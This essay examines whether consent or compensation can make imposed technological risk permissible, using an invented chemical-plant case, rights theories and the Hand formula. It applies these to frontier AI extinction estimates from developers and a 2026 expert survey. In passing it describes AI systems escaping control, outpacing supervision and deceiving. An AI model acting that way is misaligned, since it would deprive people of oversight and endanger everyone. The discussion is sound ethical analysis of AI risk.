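# Whether consent or compensation makes imposed technological risk permissible

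## What is an imposed technological risk, and why does advanced AI count as one?

Philosophers call an act or policy a risk imposition if it gives other people a chance of harm that they did not choose. Technologies often impose such risks. A chemical plant can poison the people downwind, and a car can kill someone who has never driven. Nearly everyone thinks some impositions are wrong but accepts others, since a society that forbade them all would have no traffic. People have long disagreed about what makes the difference. It might be the size of the benefits, a justification that each endangered person could accept, their consent, an equal say in the decision, or compensation.

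Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has made the dispute more pressing. Several people who build these systems say publicly that later versions could kill everyone, and they or their employers continue to build them.

### What "risk" means

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. The word also has several narrower technical senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists, among others, the unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking) and its probability (about 50%, for the chance that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life). Risk analysts mostly use the word to mean expected harm, which is the probability of the event multiplied by its severity. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 200 people comes to 0.2 expected deaths. This usage entered risk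 analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants.

Expected harm is useful for adding up risks, but it leaves out information. The certain death of one person and a one-in-a-million chance that a million people die together both amount to one expected death, yet few people would call them the same risk.

Decision theorists also distinguish decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are known, from decisions "under uncertainty", where they are unknown or only partly known. The probabilities are known for dice, and nearly known for a valve that factories have used for decades. For a new type of component, there is only an expert's estimate, which will need revising with experience. Strictly, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating a probability as known is a choice to simplify. This simplification does little damage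 with the old valve, but it can do a lot with a technology that has no track record.

### What makes a risk imposed

A rock climber chooses her risk. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts a risk that her surgeon creates. A family living below a badly maintained dam has neither created the risk nor accepted it. All of them might face the same probability of death, so judging these cases requires knowing who created the risk and whether the person bearing it agreed, as well as the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

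How much choice people have about a risk also depends on their alternatives and on what they know. A family that could easily move away has more choice than one that could not, and a family that has never heard of the dam's condition has no choice.

### The plant example

One invented case is useful for testing the arguments, because its numbers are simple and its probabilities are known by stipulation. A plant gives each of 1 million neighbours a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year. It also cuts the yearly chance of death of 50 million other people by 1 in a million each (perhaps it makes an ingredient for a medicine). So, per year:

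- among the neighbours, 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths;
- among the others, 50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 50 expected deaths prevented.

Suppose a plant operates near a million people who did not ask for it. Like air pollution, it harms people separately, and around ten die in a typical year. A second plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of exploding and killing all million neighbours at once would have the same expected deaths, but living beside it would be very different.

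Every neighbour has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by the plant this year when the risk is judged ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If it is judged ex post, by what happens to them, the plant has killed about ten people and done the rest no harm.

The neighbours' consent could be actual, tacit or hypothetical. Actual consent is agreement that people really give, as when the owner asks and they say yes. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, such as a neighbour staying when they know about the plant. Hypothetical consent is agreement that nobody actually gives but that people would give under stated conditions, such as not knowing whether they will be neighbours of the plant or among the 50 million.

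Compensation in advance is payment for bearing the risk, whether or not the plant harms anyone, so it would go to all million neighbours. Compensation after harm would go only to the families of the people the plant kills.

### What AI developers say about the danger

Down To Earth reports that in 2023 the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, endorsed the view that the risk of extinction from AI belongs alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in the industry have since estimated this risk, though their estimates do not all measure the same thing.

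On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he disliked the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. The reported answer has no deadline and no definition of "badly", so people are wrong to quote it, as they often do, as a 25% chance of extinction.

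A year later the language was blunter. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), backed him the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger on the chance of that happening: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than any human. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, according to TechCentral.ie, that "the more senior the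 employee, the more concerned they are".

This extends beyond Anthropic. In late September 2026, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research that he saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. He called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his early work on AI, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

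Coxon and Hubinger fear later AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger likewise rated the risk from current models as low. So the policy of continuing to build towards those later systems is what imposes the risk.

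Amodei has moved away from giving a single figure. In an interview with CNN on 12 September 2026, he objected that a flat 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He said the chance of something going wrong "is very low" if companies and governments take the right paths, and "could be even higher" if they take the wrong ones. He is right that this probability, unlike a valve's failure rate, depends on decisions that people have yet to make. But most people take no part in those decisions, so the risk they face includes the possibility that somebody else will choose the wrong path.

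### The 2026 Delphi study

Public statements show only the views of people who choose to speak. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group of 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

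| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe if practice does not change | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers racing one another) | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimates put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more if practice does not change, and none below 5% even with precautions.

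The threshold for catastrophe in these figures is far below extinction; a single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The probabilities of the 18 risks also shouldn't be added together, because the risks overlap and the experts never estimated their joint probability. The panel may be biased towards worry, since its members are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, some volunteered, and each rated only the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

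The panel also judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to general-purpose AI developers and to governments and regulators. One participant came close to defining an imposed risk, writing that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

### The case against the numbers

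All of these probabilities are judgements, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate them. As one would expect, estimates vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, but a quarter of the answers were at 1% or below and another quarter were at 25% or above.

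Some critics think such numbers should carry no weight in policy. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case for this view. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from records of many similar drivers, but there are no comparable past cases for extinction by AI. The usual substitutes, animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but AI development is not. Estimates of AI extinction risk are therefore subjective, and a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than that.

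Other critics dispute the scenario itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue until AI systems surpass humans. This addresses the objection about measurement, but does not by itself show that a more intelligent system would be lethal. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, says that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do "anytime soon" but finds his account of thinking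 inside the labs plausible.

Some people also suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and Axios reported that many people took it for fear marketing. The company does intend to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though firms list many dangers in investor disclosures to protect themselves.

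Normal Tech's objection to the numbers seems largely correct, and it is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But if nobody can establish the probability, developers can't show that it is as low as one in a million, and they are proceeding without having done so. A person who believes the figure is 10% and still helps to build advanced AI is, by their own estimate, imposing a 10% risk. Spread over a decade, that is roughly 1 in 100 a year for every person alive, about a thousand times the risk that each neighbour of the plant bears.

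### How the AI case differs from the plant

The plant endangers only the million people who live near it, while extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot and people in countries with no AI industry. The people at risk from AI are therefore largely the same people who might benefit from it, which is not true of the plant.

Nobody can move out of reach of a superintelligent system that has escaped control, whereas someone who lives near a hazardous site and thinks the risk is too high can at least try to sell her house.

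The worst harm from advanced AI, human extinction, is irreversible. If the plant turns out to kill thirty people a year instead of ten, inspectors can notice and close it. If AI showed its full danger by causing extinction, no one would be left to respond.

Very few people decide whether to impose this risk. Coxon called the final stretch of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take over if it paused alone, according to The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Whatever the merits of that argument, one company was able to withdraw a pledge that protected everyone. Amodei has said he is uneasy about so few private firms controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us", as reported in International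 Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*.

The race among AI developers complicates the word "imposed". If rivals would build the same systems anyway, any one company adds less to the danger than the total suggests, and a careful company might even reduce it. That affects how to divide the blame among developers, but the public still did not choose the risk.

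So frontier AI development is a risk imposition if its builders are even roughly right about the danger. Whether it is permissible depends on whether imposing a risk on people requires their consent or payment to them, and on whether either one changes how much risk is acceptable. The two answers can differ, since consent might be unnecessary for a risk as small as the plant's and still affect how large a risk anyone may impose.

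## Do people have a right not to be put at risk?

Consent and payment matter only if the people at risk have a claim that they could waive or be paid for. The obvious candidate is a right not to be put at risk. The families of the people killed by the plant undoubtedly have a complaint, but it is less clear whether someone who was put at risk and not hurt has one.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver who swerves and narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses a starker case. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeper, the chamber is empty, and the sleeper sleeps on. No amount of fun could justify this, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it. Smith takes all three as signs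 that the shooter infringed a right, even though the sleeper lost nothing.

### Why a pure risk might be wrong

The simplest explanation is that risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, defends this view in *Is risk a harm?* (2003), arguing partly from the fact that the law sometimes demands compensation or punishment for risk alone. One worry is that this view counts the same harm twice. If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist seems to have suffered both a broken leg and the risk of one, and so to be worse off than someone whose leg broke without warning. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, replies that once the injury happens, it absorbs the earlier risk. Most philosophers still reject Finkelstein's view, though Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version in which unwanted risks can harm the people exposed to them.

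*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out the best-known argument against it, which comes from Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher. Suppose a toxin in factory air causes lung disease in 25% of the men who breathe it. If the world is deterministic, each man's body already settles whether the toxin will make him ill. The 25% figure describes the group and reflects how little anyone knows about its members, so the risk does not itself harm a man who stays well. Perry still thinks that putting people at risk can infringe their rights. In his view, people's basic interest in not being injured gives them a secondary interest in others not endangering them, and a right can protect that interest too. If he is right, the plant harms about ten neighbours a year but may infringe the rights of all one million.

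Heidi Hurd, also a legal theorist, denies that a risk can be a wrong at all. She argues that to risk something is to risk a wrong, so it is circular to say that the wrong is the risking itself. Placani answers that putting someone in danger and injuring them are two different wrongs. She imagines a daughter who aims a gun at her mother but cannot shoot because a car blocks her view. The mother is unhurt, but her daughter has already treated her as a target. Placani's reply seems enough to defeat the charge of circularity.

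Placani also argues that making someone a target harms them by setting back their interest in dignity, even if they never find out. But she develops the argument only for people who intend to cause harm. She thinks reckless or negligent risks can damage someone's dignity too, and leaves open which ones do. Beth just wanted to get home, and AI developers are not trying to kill anyone, so Placani's argument does not settle their cases.

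The philosopher John Oberdiek's account does cover Beth. He compares putting someone at risk to laying a trap, which leaves them fewer safe places to step even if they never step in it. Beth made it unsafe for Adam to move towards the road, whether or not he wanted to. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, offers a counterexample. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. None of the patient's choices has become more dangerous than the others, but the surgeon has obviously done something serious to him. Placani makes a similar point using the example of shooting at a person in a coma, who has no options to lose.

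Extinction by AI is a danger much like the sponge. Almost nothing an ordinary person does will make it more or less likely, so it does not close off particular choices as Beth's driving does. Perry's explanation, that people who want to stay alive also have an interest in nobody gambling with their lives, fits better. It also doesn't require risk to be a harm, which is an advantage if *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) is right that risk is rarely or never harmful.

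### The paralysis problem

If a pure risk can wrong people, perhaps everyone has a right against all of them. The trouble is that such a right would forbid nearly everything:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm without their permission.
2. A woman who drives to work exposes every pedestrian and cyclist on her route to a small risk of death.
3. She cannot get permission from all of them.
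4. So she may not drive to work.

If people have a right not to be put at any risk of harm, a person may not even make toast, since the toaster could start a fire that kills her neighbour. Smith puts the chance of this in the order of one in billions, but the right as stated covers even risks that small. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to an account from Stockholm University, it arises from the assumptions that nobody may ever infringe a right and that a right against the risk of a harm is as strong as a right against the harm itself. Most attempts to solve the problem reject one of these assumptions.

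### Ignoring small risks

One way to repair the right is to limit it to risks above some threshold probability, perhaps 1 in 500,000, which would permit making toast and prohibit Russian roulette. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive the number, and that a fixed limit ignores how much good the risky activity does. The first objection is not decisive, because speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too.

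More seriously, a person can deliberately bring a risk below any threshold. Suppose the man playing Russian roulette first picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of death is now 1 in 600,000, below the threshold, but a bystander could still rightly stop the game.

Small risks also add up. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people downstream would each have a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, the pond infringes one person's rights and the river infringes nobody's. But the river is far more dangerous:

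- pond: 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 expected victims;
- river: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 expected victim.

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim downstream is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63% (Smith gives 64%). If the threshold for infringing a right were 1 in 50,000 a year, the plant would likewise infringe no one's rights while killing ten people a year.

The risks can also add up for one person. If a hundred such plants surrounded a town, each owner could truthfully say that his plant was below the limit, while every resident faced a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000. AI developers could make the same excuse if each added only a small part of the total danger.

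Smith's own solution keeps the threshold but applies it to how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need, rather than to its probability. If a toaster kills the neighbour, people will want to know how it happened, including whether there was a gas leak and why nobody raised the alarm. If a man dies in a game of Russian roulette, his death needs no such explanation, however many revolvers there were. Abnormality therefore separates the two cases. It also stops anyone from diluting a risk by spreading it over a crowd, because if it would be normal for someone in the crowd to die, it must be normal for at least one particular member to die.

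This view has an odd consequence, which Smith accepts. If fences and trespass laws keep people away from the river, each poisoning would need a special explanation, such as why the victim climbed the fence. Dumping there might therefore infringe no rights even if the chance of a victim were still 64%, but anyone poisoned would probably disagree.

Smith's approach has some appeal for AI, where nobody can establish the probabilities, because people can use it to argue about the risk without inventing percentages. But it does not settle the dispute. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence might think a disaster would need little special explanation, while Pinker would presumably think it would need a great deal.

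### Infringing the right and paying for it

McCarthy prefers to keep the right against every risk but deny that rights are absolute. Suppose a man suddenly falls ill and can survive only by taking medicine from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask. He may take it, although doing so infringes the owner's right. Similarly, a driver infringes the rights of everyone on her route, but may do so if her reasons are good enough. This deals with the river case, since dumping there would infringe a million rights rather than one.

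However, if wanting toast instead of bread is enough to outweigh the neighbour's right not to be endangered, the right seems to protect very little. McCarthy also needs to explain why Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers is worse than making toast, and his answer is that only the player intends to impose a risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays the game because a stranger has promised him a slice of toast. This man only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anybody, yet he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. By the same reasoning, AI developers do little to excuse themselves by saying that they don't intend to endanger anyone. They need to show that what they are trying to achieve is worth the risk.

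A duty to compensate might restore some of the right's value, because anyone who infringed it would have to pay. But requiring payment in advance brings back the paralysis. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death requires a payment of one cent, and the woman driving to work would have to find each pedestrian and pay him less than it cost to find him. Paying only after harm is much more practical, but then Adam gets nothing, and his case is the one that made a right against risk seem necessary. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further and argues that people who permissibly infringe a right do not always owe compensation.

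The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered allowing risky acts if the people who perform them compensate their victims, but victims who die cannot be compensated.

### Hansson's system of exchange

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different way out in 2003. Everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something defeats it. What defeats it is an equitable system of risk-taking, of which the exposure is a part and which works to the advantage of the person exposed. (He later added a demand for equal influence over the decisions.)

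Traffic is the easiest example. A cyclist puts up with the danger from other people's cars, and in return he can take taxis, receive parcels and call an ambulance. He does not need to benefit from each car that passes him, as long as he is better off with the whole arrangement than without it. Hansson therefore avoids paralysis without setting a threshold or treating anyone's right as trivial. The argument does not excuse Beth, because a traffic system works well without drunk drivers.

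Steigleder reaches a related view by considering the effects of a general ban or a general permission. A general ban on some risks, such as those of ordinary daily life, would restrict people's freedom too much. For other risks, a general permission would reduce potential victims' well-being too much, and anyone who imposes these risks needs sufficient reasons.

Hansson's condition is much stricter than a requirement that total benefits exceed total risks. The plant meets that requirement because it prevents 50 deaths a year and causes ten. But if the neighbours are not among the people it helps, they bear the risk without benefiting, and Hansson would say that the plant violates their right.

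The answer changes if the plant is one of many. Imagine a country of 51 regions, each with a million people and its own plant, and suppose that each plant endangers its own region and helps the other 50. Everyone then bears a yearly risk of 10 in a million from the local plant and gets a reduction of 1 in a million from each of the others:

50 − 10 = 40 fewer chances in a million of dying each year.

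Every neighbour now benefits overall, and a plant that was impermissible on its own is part of a fair exchange, even though no individual plant has become safer.

The weak point is the word "system". If it covers all of modern technology, nearly everyone gains from it compared with life in 1700, so the owner of a single harmful plant could cite the benefits of penicillin to justify the plant. If it covers only the one plant, there is no exchange. A sensible fix is to compare the system as it is with the same system without the risk in question. The 51 regions would keep their own plants but reject a 52nd that poisoned people and helped nobody.

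### Fletcher's reciprocal risks

The American legal scholar George Fletcher had suggested another test in 1972: accident victims' right to damages should depend on whether the risks were reciprocal. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither can demand damages just because the other was flying. A pilot who crashes into a house has exposed its owner to a risk that the owner did not pose to him, and should pay even if he flew carefully. More generally, Fletcher thought victims should receive damages when the defendant's risk was greater in degree than, and different in order from, any they created.

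Ordinary drivers pass this test with respect to one another. Beth fails it because a drunk driver endangers other people far more than they endanger her. The plant also fails, because its neighbours breathe its emissions and impose no risk on it in return.

Fletcher was asking who should pay after an accident, not whether anyone may impose the risk. His test also counts only risks, while Hansson's counts benefits as well, so the two can give different answers. The 51 plants satisfy Hansson's test, but the risks are not reciprocal, because the people living near a plant do not endanger its owners. Conversely, two neighbours who fire guns into the air every New Year expose each other to equal risk, but this may well benefit neither.

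People who stay out of a risky practice are a problem for both tests. In the Jotwell review, Simons mentions pedestrians who never drive and so face more danger from traffic than they create. Oberdiek responds to an even harder case, Amish farmers who reject modern transport altogether. He says people should judge a risky activity together with every other activity that has the same risk profile. The farmers may not drive, but they do other things that put people at similar risk, so they benefit from a general permission to impose risks of that size. Simons finds this promising but wonders whether it implicitly adds up benefits across different people, which Oberdiek wants to avoid.

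### Do people share in the advantages of frontier AI?

By Fletcher's test, frontier AI looks more like the plant than like traffic. The developers may endanger one another, but almost nobody else can threaten an AI company with extinction. The risk is still one-sided even though the developers would die too. Their willingness to run it is to their credit in a way, but the public imposes no risk on them in return.

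Oberdiek's reply about the Amish doesn't help here either. Farmers who own horses and light fires create risks comparable to those of a carefully driven car, but they do nothing that risks killing everyone on Earth, and neither does almost anyone else. A general permission to impose such risks would be useful to a handful of companies and governments, and everyone else could reasonably want to do without it.

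Hansson's test gives developers a better chance, because they can point to benefits. Millions of people use AI products, often for free, and many get value from them. This access counts somewhat in the developers' favor. Even paying customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, or they wouldn't buy it.

But the benefit has to come from the activity that creates the risk. Coxon and Hubinger both attribute the danger of extinction to later systems rather than current ones. If developers stopped now, people could keep the chatbots they have and avoid most of that danger. The benefit to weigh against the danger is therefore whatever the later systems would add, such as new medicines, which people do not have yet. So a person's use of a chatbot today is weak evidence that the bargain is a good one for them.

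A woman who avoids AI products doesn't get the direct benefit of using a chatbot. She may still benefit indirectly, if AI helps to discover a drug she later takes or lowers the price of things she buys. She may also lose, for example if an AI system replaces her at work. Nobody has made sure that she will gain more than she loses, and she bears the same risk of extinction as people who use AI heavily.

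The size of the risk matters as well. About 1 in 130 of the world's people die each year, or roughly 7% over a decade. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within the decade, then even if it abolished every other cause of death tomorrow, the average person would be slightly more likely to die in those ten years than if nobody had built it. The trade would be very bad for a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in the next decade is around 1%, but an eighty-year-old with heart disease might gladly accept it.

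Developers could answer that the main benefits would come after the decade, perhaps as much longer lives for everyone who survived it, in which case even the twenty-year-old might gain on balance. They could also argue that the risk is far below 10%, or that their own company reduces it. Any of these claims might be true, but the right Hansson describes belongs to each person separately. On his account, the developers need to show that the gamble works to the advantage of both the twenty-year-old and the woman who avoids their products.

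## Can benefits to others justify a risk when everyone's interests count equally?

Hansson would object to the plant because its neighbours get nothing out of it. But the plant also saves fifty other people a year, and on a simpler view that is enough to justify the risk. On this view, a risk is permissible if the sum of all the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, is positive. The sum covers everyone the risk affects, including whoever imposes it, and each gain or loss has the same weight whoever it falls on. This is the aggregative form of the equal-weight justification, so called because it adds up gains and losses across different people.

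Counting only deaths, the plant passes easily:

50 − 10 = 40 fewer deaths a year.

The view is closely related to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarians usually mean the best expected consequences. In an example from *Risk Ethics*, an engineer lets a very heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Judged by the outcome, he did the right thing, but an engineer who has to decide before the load arrives can't know the outcome.

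Consent does not matter in itself in this calculation. The total is 40 whether every neighbour agrees to the plant or every neighbour objects. What the neighbours say can still be evidence of what they want, which does count. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the 40 lives are worth $400 million a year, or $400 per neighbour. So if living in fear of the plant is worse for each neighbour than losing $400 a year, the plant does more harm than good. But an official could learn this just as well from a survey or from house prices, and if she already knew what everyone wanted, she would have no reason to ask them.

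### The Hand formula

Negligence law contains a version of the same idea. A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, and American lawyers have long described the reasonable person as impartial. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles 2001) traces this description to the 1934 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. According to the Restatement, someone deciding whether to take a risk should give "impartial consideration" to the harm it might do to others and resist the natural tendency to put their own interests first. Porat's *The Many Faces of Negligence* likewise treats unreasonably preferring one's own interests as the standard case of negligence.

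The best-known statement of the rule comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the man in charge of her had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone on board. He proposed comparing three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

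B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures, but suppose keeping a man on board costs $20 a day, and leaving the barge unattended in a crowded harbour creates a 1 in 500 daily chance of a $25,000 loss. Then P × L is $50, which is more than $20, so the owner should keep him there. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 1 in 5,000, P × L is only $5, and the man may go ashore.

The difficult part of applying the formula is usually valuing the loss, L. Gilles imagines a surgeon who could avoid a 1% chance that his patient loses the use of her left leg by ordering $1,000 of tests. Under the formula, he owes her the tests if the use of her leg is worth more than $100,000, but the formula doesn't supply its value. Some economists would measure that value by what people are willing to pay. But a rich patient can pay more to save her leg than a poor one, so on this reading the formula does not count everyone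 equally. Utilitarians avoid the problem by comparing effects on well-being instead of sums of money.

The formula also applies to the plant, again at $10 million per death. Suppose a filter would cost $5 million a year and save eight of the ten neighbours. P × L is then $80 million a year, so the owner must install it. A second filter costs the same but would prevent only one more death every ten years. Its P × L is $1 million a year, so he does not have to install it. An owner who leaves out the first filter acts wrongly, even though his plant still saves more people than it kills, because a better option was available.

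The owner could also close the plant. That would save ten neighbours a year, worth $100 million, but it would also kill fifty people. If his profit is $30 million a year and a court counts only his own losses, the formula makes him negligent for staying open. If the court also counts the fifty deaths, the burden is $530 million a year and the plant should stay open. Perry (2024, not the Perry who discussed toxins in factory air) argues that courts and scholars have mostly overlooked cases like this, in which a precaution endangers other people or deprives them of some benefit.

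Under the formula, an owner who has installed the first filter owes nothing to the families of the two neighbours he still kills each year. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises this on economic grounds. If people can impose "reasonable" risks for free, they will engage in too many risky activities, just as a factory that can dump waste for free will produce too much of it. Strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even when they were careful, would remove that incentive.

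### Killing ten to save fifty

Other critics think the whole approach is unjust. Wright argues in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that people may not create substantial risks for others, without their acceptance, merely for personal benefit, even if they expect to gain more than the others lose. This seems right about a man who speeds through a village because he loves speeding, since his pleasure, however great, should not be weighed against a child's life.

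The plant is a harder case because most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise die. Still, its neighbours die for the sake of strangers. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer because she gets the longer life, but a neighbour whom the plant kills gains nothing when fifty people elsewhere survive. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. *Risk Ethics* explains that, on the utilitarian view, a big enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another.

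If all the neighbours moved away, the plant would still make the same medicine and save the same fifty people, so the neighbours' deaths are a side effect. It therefore isn't quite accurate to say, as people often do, that the plant uses its neighbours for the benefit of others. A company that tested a drug on unwilling villagers would be using them in a much more literal sense.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reply that forbidding the plant also leaves people to die. The fifty never agreed to go without the medicine, and nobody proposes to give them a veto. They are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance, but nobody can identify the ten in advance either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made it slow and expensive to build, which increased the use of fossil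 fuels and helped to cause climate change. He probably overstates their influence, since cheap coal and gas also played a part, but preventing one risk can leave people exposed to a worse one.

The disagreement is about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and by how much. The plant is permissible as long as causing a death is no more than five times as bad. Someone who thinks no number of lives saved could make up for causing one death should also want to ban ambulances, because they occasionally hit and kill people. It might also be a mistake to compare totals instead of comparing one neighbour's complaint with one patient's.

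### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Suppose the chance that the new system would kill everyone was only one in a million:

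8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

On the equal-weight view, 8,000 expected deaths are not automatically too many, just as the plant's ten are not, though Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". About 60 million people die every year. A system that reduced that number by one part in 5,000 for a single year would prevent 12,000 deaths, and one good drug could do that much. So on this view, the benefits of a really useful AI system might well justify a one-in-a-million risk.

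The risk is much harder to justify at the probabilities that some AI researchers give. Each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate of 10% comes to 800 million, about as many people as die from all causes in 13 years. Häggström also puts the current risk in double digits. He accepts that others can contest this, but thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

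Even so, he won't call a one-in-a-million risk wrong based on the multiplication alone. Blaise Pascal argued that a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly cost, and similar reasoning leads to absurd results. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation, which would make it the best charitable donation in history, yet almost everyone would refuse.

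One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but then anyone can divide a large risk into pieces that are each too small to count, as with the 100,000 revolvers. Decision theorists have not found a rule that avoids both problems. The AI debate may not need one, because one in a million is far higher than the stranger's odds, and people routinely fasten their seat belts against smaller risks. The dispute would matter a great deal only if the risk from AI were closer to one in a trillion.

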